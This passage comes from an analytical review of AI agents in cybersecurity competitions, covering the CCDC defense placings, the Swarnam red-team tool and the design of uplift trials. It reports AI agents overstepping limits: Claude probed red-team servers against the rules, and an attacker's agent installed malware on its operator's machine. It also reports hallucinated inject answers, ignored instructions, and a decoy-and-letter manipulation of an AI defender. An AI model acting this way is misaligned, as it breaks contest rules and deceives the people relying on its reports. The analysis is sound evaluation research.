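The company's next experiment, described in a 2026 paper also titled *Cybersecurity AI*, gave some agents strategic advice. First, a language model turns an agent's log into an attack graph, a map of the steps an attacker might take to reach its goal. For the web shop, one route might run through the search box and another through a badly protected administrator login. A program then calculates a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans for attacker and defender in which neither side could do better by changing only its own plan. Finally, a language model summarizes the result and adds the summary to the agent's instructions.

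The researchers tested this on the same two easy machines, with alias1 on both sides. They gave the advice to the attacker, the defender or both. In one version, both agents on a team also shared a single graph and could see each other's work. The table gives each version's wins and losses against a team without advice, as percentages of all matches. The rest were draws.

| Who gets the advice | Cowsay machine | Pingpong machine |
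|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | 33.3% won, 42.9% lost | 19% won, 23.8% lost |
| Defender only | 57.1% won, 28.6% lost | 25% won, 15% lost |
| Both, with separate graphs | 52.9% won, 23.5% lost | 13.6% won, 31.8% lost |
| Both, with a shared graph | 38.1% won, 33.3% lost | 52.4% won, 28.6% lost |

According to the abstract, the shared-graph team wins "roughly 2:1" against the team without advice. That figure comes from Pingpong alone, where the ratio was 1.8 to 1. On Cowsay the ratio was only 1.1 to 1, and advising only the defender worked better.

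According to the paper, each pairing played 25 matches, but the reported percentages are not all multiples of four, as 25 matches would require. The shared-graph results fit 21 matches on each machine, with 11 wins to 6 on Pingpong and 8 to 7 on Cowsay. If the teams were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11–6 would occur about a third of the time. The combined score of 19–13 could also easily be due to chance (p of about 0.38).

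There is stronger evidence that a shared graph beats separate ones. Its results of 55% to 15% on Cowsay and 42.9% to 14.3% on Pingpong fit a combined record of 20–6, which would be unlikely between equal teams (p ≈ 0.009). But the version with separate graphs had done worse than no advice on Pingpong, so beating it doesn't show that the advice helps. The shared-graph agents could also see each other's work, which might have helped them without any game theory. Running a team with shared context and no advice would have tested this.

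The same paper reports 44 attacks on an undefended machine. Agents succeeded in 2 of 15 attempts without advice, 20.0% of attempts with advice written by fixed rules, and 6 of 14 attempts (42.9%) with advice written by a language model. The abstract's comparison, in which the advice raised success from 20.0% to 42.9%, is therefore between two groups that both had advice. The difference between no advice and model-written advice is promising but not statistically significant (p of about 0.11).

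*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* nevertheless repeats the 2:1 figure as an advantage "in Attack & Defense scenarios", without mentioning that the figure came from one very easy machine.

### Results from newer models

Published matches in which AI teams both attack and defend seem to include no models from after 2025. Later studies have tested stronger models on parts of the problem.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), another study from Alias Robotics, tested an AI attacker on simulated networks with and without AI defenders, which did not attack anyone. On networks of 6 and 30 machines, an attacker captured every flag when unopposed but none against the best defensive set-up. On a simulated company network, defenders using Claude Opus 4.6 slowed the attacker by a factor of three and reduced the number of machines it took over by 45%.

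A smaller model defending the company network detected the attacker ten times sooner than Opus 4.6 did, so it would have ranked first in a study that measured only detection. But it failed to replace the network's passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took control of 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

Attackers did much better in a test that included GPT-5.6 Sol, described in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026). In each of 117 rounds, a defending agent changed a program's code and an attacking agent then responded. The attacker won 115 rounds, but it could read the patch before attacking. It also won if the patch broke the program, and the researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail, so the result doesn't show that attackers got past 98% of patches. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they are not 117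 independent trials.

Whether attack or repair scored higher again depended on the target. In a separate experiment with GPT-6 Sol, repair scored 0.07 higher than attack, on a scale from 0 to 1, across 15 matched pairs of tasks. Without one of the five programs, attack scored 0.17 higher. In another comparison, of 209 publicly known flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. The 95% interval for that difference was 14 to 31 percentage points when Heldt and colleagues treated the flaws as independent, and 7 to 38 when they grouped flaws from the same software project.

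Defenders have also improved at patching flaws without breaking the software. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the best agent succeeded on 67% of tasks at the first attempt. The agents had to find the flaws themselves, and each patch had to stop the exploit and keep the software working. In Cyber Mayhem, 23.9% of teams patched a flaw and kept full availability, but they had 15 minutes and faced an opponent, so comparing the two rates does not show how much of the difference is due to better models.

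## Collegiate cyber defense: an all-AI team against human attackers

Cyber Mayhem matched AI agents against each other. In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), an annual contest for US university students, all-AI teams have defended networks against human attackers. Anthropic entered Claude in 2025 and 2026, and the organizers scored it alongside teams of up to eight students.

Every team takes over a copy of the same unfamiliar and insecure company network, with services such as websites, email and file sharing. The team has one or two days to secure the network, keep the services running and complete business tasks called injects, which usually arrive as repair tickets or messages from a boss. Meanwhile, a red team of volunteers, many of them security professionals, breaks in, steals data and shuts things down.

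Under NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), the national rulebook, organizers immediately disqualify a team for offensive activity outside its own network. A CCDC team therefore plays only the defensive half of an attack-defense contest. Teams can't steal each other's flags or copy each other's exploits, which removes two of the main sources of interference at FAUST CTF. They still affect each other through the red team, because the time its members spend on one network leaves less for the others.

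### Half the points are for office work

The national rules say that teams gain points for services and injects and lose them for intrusions, but not how much each one counts. The league that runs the Northeast region does give weights, in NECCDL's *Northeast Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition 2026 Season Regional Blue Team Packet* (2026). On a scale where a perfect score is 100, a team gets

50 × share of service points earned + 50 × share of inject points earned − intrusion penalty

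The penalty can't exceed 50. The organizers check services at fixed intervals, and a failed check earns nothing. Late answers to injects also earn nothing. A team that accurately reports an intrusion may win back points it lost to that intrusion, but a very poor report can lead to a larger loss of points.

Suppose one team earns 90% of the service points and half of the inject points, and loses 20 points to intrusions. Its score is 45 + 25 − 20 = 50. A second team earns 60% of the service points and 90% of the inject points, and loses 25 points to intrusions. Its score is 30 + 45 − 25 = 50. The teams tie, even though the first is clearly better at defending a network.

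This matters for a trial because language models are good at producing documents. An assistant that only raised a team's inject score from 50% to 80% would add 15 points, as much as the same gain in its service score would add. The assistant could add more by writing better incident reports. Researchers interested in security would have to report the three parts separately.

The rules do avoid one problem of the Cyber Grand Challenge and Cyber Mayhem, where a team could do well by leaving its machines alone. An idle CCDC team would earn nothing for injects and could lose everything it earned for services because of the red team.

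Teams in the Northeast can also use points to have the organizers restore a broken server to its original state. Each team has 1,000 points for help, and unlike under most rules for repairs, the number of points required rises with use. Each restoration takes 30 points times the next Fibonacci number (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13), so seven would take 990 points. An agent could recover from wrecking a server occasionally without using many points, but not from doing so every hour. A trial could use the number of requests as a rough count of the servers each team couldn't rescue, regardless of who broke them.

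### Four placings

Of Claude's four known results, Anthropic published the two from 2025. The only source for the 2026 Western regional result is *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026), a blog post by a member of the red team there. The national result appears in *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (The Star, 2026), a reprinted New York Times story, and a second post by Qweary gives the same placing.

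| Contest | Claude's place | Other teams it beat |
|---|---|---|
| Western qualifier, February 2025 | 10th of 28 | 18 of 27 (67%) |
| Western regional, March 2025 | 6th of 9 | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Western regional, March 2026 | 5th of 9 | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Nationals, April 2026 | 7th of 11 | 4 of 10 (40%) |

Anthropic also had two teams of agents in the 2026 Western qualifier, according to Qweary, but their placings don't seem to be public.

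The opposition got stronger at each stage, because weaker teams drop out at the qualifier and the nationals bring together nine regional winners and one wildcard. Beating 40% of the national field could easily be harder than beating 67% of the teams at a qualifier. These results are not good evidence of a decline since the first contest, or of an improvement between the two regionals. Only the top two teams in the Western region could advance, so a student team that came fifth there would not have reached the nationals. Anthropic arranged a place for Claude.

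The national result is also outside the official ranking, because NCCDC's rules exclude exhibition teams from placement. Dakota State University's announcement of its win, *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026), counts only ten teams, and Western Washington University (2026) lists all ten. Dakota State won, the University of Virginia came second and Western Washington came third. UT San Antonio came sixth, according to its *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026). Claude therefore finished ahead of four of the remaining six teams, which were Stanford, Central Florida, DePaul, Colorado Boulder, Massachusetts Lowell and UC Irvine.

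Almost everything else changed too. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* names Sonnet 3.7 as the company's most advanced available model around the time of the spring 2025 contests, while a letter the AI team printed in March 2026 was signed "Anthropic Opus". At the first qualifier, Anthropic's researchers accidentally gave Claude an outdated version of the tool it used to run commands. By the regional seven weeks later, they had fixed this and divided the work among specialized agents, some for securing machines and others for responding to intrusions. The 2026 regional network was the largest yet, and some attackers used AI agents of their own.

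The placings are also too coarse to reveal much. An entrant that was no better or worse than its opponents would be equally likely to finish in any of nine places, with a standard deviation of 2.6 places. The move from sixth to fifth is much smaller than that, and all four of Claude's results are within 0.6 standard deviations of the middle of the field.

A team can fall several places in a single bad hour. *CCDC*, a retrospective by Magill, who captained the University of Central Florida's team for most of the 2026 season, describes the second day of that year's nationals. The team was competing for first place in uptime when the attackers used their access to the hypervisor, the software that runs all of a team's virtual machines. The team responded, but half an hour later it lost access to everything, with hours still to play. In 2024, the same university won after appearing in none of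 the category rankings at the end of the first day.

Similar placings can reflect opposite strengths. Anthropic says that at the 2025 regional, Claude's services held up better under attack than the human teams' did. At the 2026 regional, according to Qweary, Claude trailed most student teams in uptime but submitted a huge number of inject responses. Without scores for each part of the contest, outsiders can't tell whether Claude got worse at defending between the two events or faced tougher attacks.

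Anthropic could probably settle some of this, but as of September 2026 its security research blog listed its account of the 2025 contests and nothing on those of 2026. Nobody appears to have reported an all-AI entry since the nationals in April either. This is unsurprising because the nationals end each season and the qualifiers are usually held early in the year.

### Fish, letters and a breach of the rules

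Some of the most useful results are failures. One server at the 2025 regional played an animation of an aquarium whenever anyone logged in. A person could have stopped it by pressing Control-C, but the fish, drawn in text characters, filled Claude's context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. The system then summarized the session for a new copy of Claude, but the goal of logging in was lost, and Claude never got into the server.

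Summaries had also caused trouble at the qualifier. Claude wrote down its progress whenever it ran short of space. This generally worked, but Claude eventually drifted into what Anthropic calls "quasi-philosophical rumination" instead of continuing the task. Anthropic says it still does not entirely understand why.

Neither failure required a clever attacker. Researchers could reproduce both in a test without opponents, one by adding an animated login screen and the other by running the test for eight hours, but they would first have to think of including those conditions. At CCDC, people other than the researchers had built the network, and they had no reason to make it easy for an agent to read.

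Qweary's blog is the only source for the failures reported from 2026. Qweary took part in much of what the post describes, but saw it from the attackers' side and did not have the AI team's logs. Qweary had also built an AI attack tool for the event and asked Anthropic to sponsor the red team's use of Claude.

According to the post, Qweary believes the AI team completed more inject responses than all the other teams combined. Volunteer judges found over half of its responses nonsensical, hallucinatory or incomplete. The first claim is hard to take literally. If every team received the same injects and Claude answered each one once, the eight student teams must have answered fewer than an eighth of them on average, which seems very unlikely for teams that had qualified for a regional final. The count more likely includes repeated attempts or reports that nobody had asked for.

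That also makes the rejection rate hard to interpret. For example, if Claude answered each of 20 injects three times and the judges rejected 35 of the 60 answers (58%), the other 25 could cover anywhere from nine to all 20 injects. A trial should count the tasks that each team completed acceptably. It should also measure the time judges spent on rejected answers, because somebody at a real company would have to read those too.

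On the second day, one inject required each team to print a message on a thermal printer. The AI team had no thermal printer, so it used an ordinary one to print a letter to the red team. "I do not sleep. I do not take breaks," it wrote. It also claimed to have found the attackers' control server and several of their back doors, including an account called svc_backup.

Qweary had planted that account on all of the AI team's machines as a decoy, hoping that the defenders would remove it, feel safe, and miss better-hidden access. If that happened, a trial that counted back doors found would have credited Claude for falling for a trick. Researchers could avoid this by asking the attackers for a list of everything they planted, then checking what still worked at the end.

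The red team replied that Claude had the wrong control server and suggested that it look more closely at its own services and files. Just afterward, another attacker took down the AI team's router. When the router came back, the agents began restoring services, then started shutting them down again, apparently because they now believed the red team had compromised those services. The agents eventually corrected this, but many services took a long time to recover.

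Qweary thinks this demonstrates that an opponent can talk an AI agent into harming itself. That is plausible, since the agents read the message and then acted roughly as someone who believed it would. But the router had failed at almost the same moment, and agents that lose contact with half their network might well conclude that intruders are inside, as they in fact were. Researchers could check the agents' logs for whether they cited the message before switching anything off. To measure the effect, they could send such a message to a random half of the AI teams and a neutral one to the rest.

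Claude then began scanning and probing the red team's servers. The national rules call for immediate disqualification for this, but the organizers only talked to the AI team about it. The letter may also have broken the national rules, which forbid teams to initiate contact with the red team during play, although regional events can change those rules. Claude's fifth place therefore depended partly on the organizers' leniency, and it is unclear whether they would have treated a student team the same way.

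Decisions like these could badly distort a trial. If the organizers disqualified AI teams that attacked outside systems and the researchers left those teams out of the analysis, only the better-behaved AI teams would remain in the comparison. It would be better to block such traffic at the network's edge, record the attempt, apply a penalty fixed in advance and keep every team in the results.

### Attackers choose their targets

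A blue team's result depends heavily on who attacks it and how hard. Anthropic acknowledges that at the 2025 qualifier, where Claude had its best placing, the red team targeted Claude less aggressively than the human teams. Anthropic doesn't say how much less, so readers can't correct for the difference.

At the 2026 Western regional, every attacker could attack every team. About 30 people served on the red team over the two days, and its leader sometimes asked them to put more or less pressure on particular teams. That may be good teaching, but it means the organizers partly controlled how heavily each team was attacked. The AI team was also an unusually interesting target. Qweary had been studying the weaknesses of AI defenders, and after the letter, several attackers evidently enjoyed provoking the AI team, including one who told it to point a "space laser" at another team.

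According to Qweary (2026), in *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals*, each blue team at the nationals was assigned two to four attackers, who rarely touched the other teams. The New York Times story names two attackers assigned to the AI team, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, both experienced professionals. Qweary's group had four and attacked the student team that finished one place above Claude. Two attackers may do less damage than four, or more if they are better. Because each team had only one group of attackers, no analysis can separate the quality of the defense from the quality of the attack.

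To address this, the groups of attackers could rotate. In a 16-hour contest with 11 teams, each group could spend about 87 minutes on each network. But the organizers would have to restore every network between visits. Otherwise, back doors left by one group would help the next, and each team's result would depend on the order of its attackers. Randomly assigning groups to teams for the whole contest is simpler, but a trial would then need many groups as well as many teams.

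Starting conditions vary too. Magill says that the Southeast region lets attackers plant access before the students sit down, and that teams at the 2026 nationals had not expected the red team to be given hypervisor access. The number of intrusions in one region therefore can't serve as a baseline for another.

Hiding which teams have AI would be difficult. Magill's team wrote its own intrusion detection software, Red Baron, and found that attackers at both its regional and the nationals had prepared ways to break it and looked for it on machines to identify Central Florida's team. An agent that files reports faster than any human would be even easier to recognize. The trial would understate how much AI helps defenders if attackers then concentrated on the AI teams out of curiosity or pride, and overstate it if they avoided those teams because student teams were easier to attack. Researchers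 should at least log how many hours each attacker spends on each team, and could have the organizers add standard attacks, as in the Cyber Grand Challenge's qualifying round.

### Thirty-two agents and eight students

The AI team had less equipment to defend than the student teams. At the 2025 regional, Anthropic could not reproduce the human teams' physical set-up, so Claude was excused from protecting devices such as security cameras. In 2026, it also had no thermal printer and no control panel for a simulated hydroelectric plant. Qweary describes attackers repeatedly setting off the panels' lights and sirens, and some student teams unplugged theirs even though it lost them points. The AI team faced neither the attacks nor the distraction. The missing equipment could have helped or hurt its score, and neither Anthropic nor Qweary explains whether the organizers adjusted for it.

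The simplest fix would be to score all teams only on the systems they have in common. That would correct the points, but students who spent an hour silencing a siren would still have had less time for their web servers.

The New York Times reports that Claude had as many as 32 agents at the nationals, against eight students on each of the other teams. Qweary puts the number at the regional at 30 to 40. An agent isn't equivalent to a person, so the advantage may be smaller than it sounds. Several agents may wait for the same answer or repeat each other's work, and one student who knows where the firewall is may be more useful than all of them. Computing cost and the hours people spent preparing and supervising the agents would be a better basis for comparison. Two Anthropic research fellows ran the team at the regional, and the company's employees gave it little help at the nationals, but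 no figure for either the computing cost or the hours seems to be public.

The students also had access to AI. Anthropic gave each student team at the 2026 regional $100 of Claude usage, while the AI team, by Qweary's account, had no limit. Magill says students at the nationals could use only a chat assistant, not agents. The national rules also ban team-written tools that rely on outside cloud processing, so students could not simply bring a similar system of their own. These contests compared autonomous agents with people who had some AI help, and an uplift trial would need a third group with none.

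Such a trial would also have to treat the assistant as part of the network under attack. Qweary reports that one attacker at the regional broke into every student team's router, reached the machines that held the teams' access keys for Claude, and used the keys to read all their conversations with it. The red team could have learned from those conversations what each team had noticed and planned to fix next, a risk that doesn't arise when a defender uses a chatbot in a static exercise.

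## AI-assisted human attackers at the 2026 Western regional

Some of the attackers who faced Claude at the 2026 Western regional also used Claude. Of the eight student volunteers on the red team, four used Swarnam, a tool Qweary built on Anthropic's Claude Code, and four did not. This seems to be the closest published example of an uplift comparison among people attacking a defended network, but no results have been published for either group.

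Swarnam consists of eight AI agents, one of which coordinates the others. Each agent has its own job, such as scouting a network or keeping access to it, and they share information through text files. A person chooses which teams and machines Swarnam targets and how much it may do without asking. In *Building Swarnam*, Qweary (2026) describes putting it together in about three weeks.

### Four students with the tool and four without

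Qweary noticed an "immense" difference in output between people who used Swarnam and people who didn't, and says everyone who used or watched it agreed. Qweary also suspects that students who worked by hand learned more. These are impressions from a busy weekend and are not based on a count of what each student achieved.

The post calls the split an "organic comparison group", which suggests that nobody assigned the students at random. If they chose for themselves, the four who tried Swarnam may have been keener or had more experience with AI. At another regional a week earlier, two red team members had bought Claude subscriptions with their own money after watching Qweary use the tool. People that eager might well do better even without AI.

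Random assignment would have helped only a little with groups this small. If two of the eight students were far better than the rest, a random split would put both in the same group 43% of the time. There are also only 70 ways to choose four students from eight. Even if every student with Swarnam had outscored every student without it, a two-sided test comparing this result with all the other possible splits would give p = 2/70, or about 0.029, so no result could have met the 0.005 threshold in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

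The two groups also worked on the same red team. Qweary gave teammates access that Swarnam had recorded and finished attacks they had started, so a student without the tool could still have benefited from it. For example, if each student with Swarnam reported 12 findings, and each student without it reported 4 alone plus 3 more from access that the tool found, the measured gain would be 5 findings instead of 8.

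Interference among the attackers could also make the tool look better than it was. Every attacker could attack every team, so students in both groups might find the same flaw. If the organizers credited only the first report, a faster student with Swarnam would take credit that a slower student would otherwise have earned. A noisy attack by one student could prompt a team to change its passwords, which might lock out the others.

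Qweary spent much of the first day helping students set up and learn Swarnam. Those students therefore had coaching from its builder as well as the tool itself, though they may also have lost hours to setup. Qweary found that results varied enormously with people's experience of language models. In interviews for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), several researchers who run uplift studies in biology and chemistry likewise said that results depended heavily on participants' skill with AI tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting AI evaluations in those fields, suggests training both groups. For a fair comparison at the regional, the students without Swarnam would also have needed equal coaching in ordinary tools.

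### Thirty tickets in a day

The only before-and-after figure is for Qweary, not the students. Attackers file tickets to claim points for intrusions. Qweary filed over 30 on the first day, compared with 5 to 10 findings per event before Swarnam. Neither of Qweary's posts about the regional gives the number the organizers accepted. Judges at the same event rejected over half of the AI defenders' answers to business tasks, so a high number of submissions may not indicate much success.

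The increase was at least threefold if each ticket represents a separate finding, but it may not. The teams defended copies of the same network, so one flaw could let an attacker into several of them. If Qweary filed a separate ticket for each affected team, four flaws present in all nine networks would produce 36 tickets.

A lot had changed besides the tool. The regional had nearly twice as many scored services as the season's earlier invitationals, which gave attackers more to find on each network, but it had only nine teams to attack, compared with 45 at one of the invitationals. Qweary was also late in a first season on a red team and had practiced for months alongside experienced attackers. Meta's before-and-after study of hacking with Llama had the same problem.

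Qweary had also used the Western organizers' recordings of network traffic from past contests to prepare Swarnam for the kinds of network the organizers usually build. A person who had studied them would have had an advantage too, so a fair comparison would give the recordings to both groups or to neither.

The second day's results can't settle the matter because, after the first day, the head of the scoring staff told the red team to submit only findings that were new, creative or particularly damaging. Any trial that relies on people to judge reports could produce more reports than the judges can handle, and the group with AI would probably reach that limit first. If the judges then become stricter or start skipping reports, the data will miss part of the uplift.

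Qweary is not a neutral source, having built Swarnam to test a theory that AI will widen attackers' advantage over defenders. The event also brought Qweary job leads and an invitation to speak. Qweary writes candidly about what went wrong, which makes those parts of the posts easier to believe. Stanford Applied Cyber lists its team's first place at the regional, but there appears to be no independent account of how much the attackers using Swarnam achieved.

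Qweary thinks the biggest personal benefit of Swarnam was organizational, because it kept track of every machine the attackers had entered and what they had done there. At the invitational, 8 to 12 attackers had to cover 45 teams, and Qweary could not keep it all straight. A trial that only timed break-ins would miss this benefit, so it would also have to record how many networks each person could keep working on at once.

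*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behavior rather than aim for statistical power. Qweary's posts are useful as that kind of description because they suggest what to measure. They can't establish how large the benefit was, which a government would want to know when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

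### What the AI group actually received

Anthropic wanted to see how Claude affected both sides, so the organizers routed the accounts it sponsored through a proxy that logged their use. Swarnam did not work well with the proxy, so by the middle of the first day the organizers had given the attackers keys to connect directly. The organizers fixed the proxy problem between the two days. The logs therefore probably lack much of the first day, when Qweary filed the 30 tickets and the attackers established most of their access.

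The missing sessions were not a random sample either. Qweary ran one copy of Swarnam on sponsored access and another on a personal account, and found that the copy on the personal account worked better. Some students also switched to their own accounts. If the logs mainly cover sponsored sessions, they understate how well the tool can work. Xi and colleagues addressed part of this problem at CSAW by requiring entrants to submit their conversation logs, their agents' code and a record of what the agents did. This makes each participant responsible for providing the evidence, but it won't catch someone who uses an undisclosed second account.

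Refusals made the AI assistance uneven. At one point, a sponsored copy of Swarnam refused all red team work. Qweary was used to such interruptions, but some of the students were not and fell back on less effective actions or personal accounts.

Suppose a working tool would add ten findings a day, and the four students can use it for 100%, 80%, 40% and 20% of the day. If the benefit is proportional to the time, the average gain is six findings. That is a good estimate of the gain when organizers hand out this tool under these conditions, but it is too low for attackers whose model never refuses. Leaving out the two students who had the most trouble would raise the average to nine, but it would make the comparison with the other group unfair because only the students who were best at handling the tool would remain.

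Budgets also differed. Anthropic initially offered the whole red team $100 of Claude usage, the same amount it gave each student team. Qweary asked for about $100 per attacker, pointing out that the AI team had no limit. Anthropic raised the amount, but Qweary doesn't give the final figure.

AI budgets can differ widely between contests. The slides for the Northeast Collegiate Cyber Defense League's *Regional Awards Ceremony* (2026), from a regional held a week earlier, name Claude "Red Team MVP", presumably as a joke, and put the cost at over $3,000. For a red team of ten, that is over $300 each. A student team in the West had $100, or about $17 each if it had six members, as Qweary assumed. Two trials that gave people access to the same model could easily get different results if one provided $17 per person and the other $300.

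The student defenders also had AI, so even with perfect data, a comparison of attackers would have shown only how much AI helps people attack AI-assisted defenders. That benefit could be smaller than the benefit against unassisted defenders if the defenders' assistants spot intrusions quickly, or larger if AI helps attackers keep up with opponents who would otherwise be too fast for them.

The attacker who read the student teams' conversations with Claude could also have narrowed the gap between the groups. Anything that attacker shared would have helped students with and without Swarnam, and someone who can read the other side's plans needs an assistant less. Organizers could reduce this risk by keeping AI accounts on separate computers outside the contested network.

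### Speed and mistakes at the nationals

At the national final a month later, experienced attackers also found AI most useful for doing several things at once. Dan Borges had agents work through several dozen machines while he planned the next stage of the attack. "I can go fast, and I can go wide," he told the New York Times, in the story that The Star reprinted. One of the agents installed malicious software on Borges's own computer, apparently to find out what the software could do.

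David Cowen's agents broke into a machine while he was out getting lunch. AI may therefore give attackers more working hours as well as more speed, so a trial should record how long people are at the keyboard. But Cowen thought the agents were only as good as the people using them. He and his partner, Evan Anderson, gave the agents narrow tasks rather than letting them choose their own goals, and tried to catch serious mistakes.

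Qweary had a similar experience. At the regional, Swarnam's agents could not use the attack software directly, so the coordinator had to run it for them one request at a time. Halfway through the first day of the nationals, Qweary started a second copy of Swarnam because one could not keep up. By the end, the tool's records listed 44 ways of keeping access across 13 machines. That is a lot for one person to track, though some may no longer have worked.

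Swarnam also ignored one of its standing instructions despite repeated reminders in its prompts. While checking what Swarnam had left behind, Qweary found a privileged account that a defender had created, and the attackers made good use of it for the rest of the contest. It is hard to say how a trial should credit that discovery. A comparison of total scores would count it as a benefit of AI, but it happened because the AI made a mistake and an attentive person checked.

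Several attackers had trouble with refusals at the nationals, especially when the target was a simulated water treatment plant. On the first night, Anthropic also flagged Qweary's account for a possible breach of its terms, then approved it by morning. If approval had taken another day, Qweary would have lost AI assistance. The organizers' choice of targets could also affect the measured uplift, because the same assistant might look much less useful on a network with a lot of simulated industrial equipment than on an ordinary office network.

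Qweary also revised Swarnam's instructions that evening, so the tool was different on the second day. *Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers to keep the same model version throughout a trial. For a tool like this, they would also have to keep the same instructions, or at least record every change and analyze the days separately.

After the nationals, Qweary wrote that the gap between attackers with and without AI was still widening. But the only result in points doesn't show that Swarnam gave Qweary's group an advantage over the rest of the red team. The group of four earned over 2,500 points in accepted reports against its assigned student team, a total Qweary considers about average for the attackers there. This isn't strong evidence against Swarnam, since other groups also used AI and Qweary thought the defenders were exceptional.

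### Strong teams are more likely to bring agents

More participants would let researchers measure differences more precisely, but would not remove selection bias if people chose for themselves whether to use AI. One example is Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a large contest in which companies' security teams worked on a shared set of challenges and did not attack each other. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* counts 54 teams with at least one account designated for an AI agent, including 17 of the top 25 teams but only 16 of the next 75.

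Agents might have helped those 17 teams reach the top, or the best teams might have been more likely to bring agents. Hack The Box acknowledges that the pattern doesn't prove that agents improved performance. The same pattern could appear even if agents had no effect. If the top 25 teams solved 30 challenges each and the next 75 solved 10 each, whatever tools they used, the adoption rates above would give teams with agents an average of 20.3 solves and teams without them an average of 12.4, a difference of 64%. Even if using an agent had reduced each team's total by five solves, the teams with agents would still be ahead, by 15.3 to 12.4.

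The agents' own results don't settle the question. Their accounts made up 2.7% of those registered and earned 4.6% of the points, or about 1.7 times as many points per account as the others. But only 46 of the 93 agent accounts were active, as Pogorelec also reports, and some of the people who registered may never have played either. An agent may also have solved challenges that a teammate would have solved later, which would save the team time but earn it no extra flags. Someone who pasted a challenge into a chatbot and submitted the answer from a personal account would not have been counted as an agent, so teams without agent accounts can't be treated as teams without AI.

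Trends over time are also hard to interpret. The median solve came 26.1 hours into the 2024 contest, 16.3 hours into the 2025 contest and 13.8 hours into the 2026 contest. The number of teams that solved every challenge rose from two to three to 15. Hack The Box calls AI a leading accelerator but concedes that it can't isolate a single cause from its data, because the challenges, the teams and their preparation all changed. About 80% of the speedup had happened by 2025, while nearly all of the growth in perfect scores came afterward, so the two trends may well have different causes.

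NeuroGrid, the company's 2025 contest, also lacked random assignment. AI-assisted teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human-only teams across the whole field and 1.69 times their rate among the top 5%. The smaller figure could mean that AI adds less to strong teams. It could also mean that the human-only group included many casual teams, which inflated the first figure, or that the best teams were running out of challenges to solve.

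In the result most favorable to humans, the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32. The difference in group size makes this comparison unreliable too. According to *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, there were 958 human-only teams and 120 with AI. If AI made no difference and the teams in both groups were equally good, the best team overall would come from the human-only group 89% of the time.

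## Scoring, variance and cost compared: how large a trial would have to be

A contest with hundreds of players may give an experimenter only one independent result, because at most of these events any team could steal from any other team, crash its systems or learn from it. Two results are independent if nothing that happens in one can affect the other. The table counts the groups at each event that had little or no way to affect anyone outside the group.

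| Contest | How participants score | Opponents | Length | Independent results | Known costs | Main source of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUST CTF 2025 | Flags stolen, flags protected, availability | 139 human teams | 9 hours | 1 | €1,792 for the top three, €64 per service | Early leads that grow, copied exploits |
| Cyber Grand Challenge final | Availability × security × evaluation | 6 machines | Over 9 hours | 1 | $3.75 million in prizes | Faulty patches, measurement error |
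| AI Cyber Challenge final | Flaws found and patched | None | 143 hours | Up to 7 | $359,000 for computing | Systems that stopped working |
| DEF CON 2018, ranked challenges | Rank in each round | 23 human teams | At least 2 days | At most 1 per challenge | None found | Points only for the top five |
| TryHackMe's King of the Hill | Time holding the machine | Up to 9 people | 1 hour | 1 per game | None found | Who gets in first |
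| Cyber Mayhem | Flags and availability | 1 AI team | 15 minutes | 1 per match | About $9 of model use per match | Draws, differences between machines |
| Collegiate nationals 2026 | Services and business tasks, minus intrusions | 2 to 4 human attackers per team | 2 days | Up to 11 | None found | Skill of the assigned attackers |
| Attackers at the 2026 Western regional | Accepted reports of intrusions | 9 defended networks | 2 days | 1 | More than $100 of AI use | Shared access, judges' decisions |

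The 2017 iCTF, a 24-hour contest with 317 registered teams, was an extreme case of one team affecting all the others. *Shell We Play A Game?* (Trickel, Disperati and colleagues, 2017) describes how one team took over machines belonging to nearly all the others and used them to flood a single rival with connections. After 18 hours, the router carrying all the game's traffic stopped accepting connections, and the organizers had to end the contest early. In a trial, one participant would have cut short the results of both groups.

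The known costs leave out most of the labor. *CTF for education* (2026) notes that the attackers at the collegiate contests are volunteers. *Poster* (Schneider, Neef and Koch, 2026), a look back at 20 years of playing and organizing contests, reports that university students spend a semester writing the vulnerable services for ENOWARS as part of a course. FAUST CTF's main prizes come to about €13 per team. A research institute that had to hire people for all this work would pay far more.

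Researchers also have to choose the unit of randomization, such as individuals or teams. Assigning individuals makes little sense when teammates share a screen or a chat channel, because one person's assistant would help the whole team. Teams are a better unit, but organizers of online contests can't control their size. Schneider and colleagues report that some online teams have 50 or more members, while on-site contests can limit teams to between 5 and 10.

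Even whole teams can affect each other if they play in the same contest. Researchers could avoid this by giving AI to every team at some contests and to no team at others, but they would then need many contests. If the results of any two teams at the same contest have a correlation of ρ, a contest with m teams contains about as much information as

m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent teams. With 140 teams and an assumed correlation of only 0.05, that is 18. Assigning teams within each contest avoids this loss, because an outage that hits everyone affects both groups, but it allows interference.

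### How an opponent distorts the comparison

Suppose teams A and B play under a zero-sum rule, in which a team gains one point for each flag it steals and loses one for each flag stolen from it. Without AI, each team steals 10 flags, and both finish with zero points. If A gets an AI assistant and steals 16, A finishes with 6 points and B with −6. The gap is 12 points, although AI added only six flags. If both teams get the assistant and each steals 16, both finish with zero again, even though both attack better than they did without AI.

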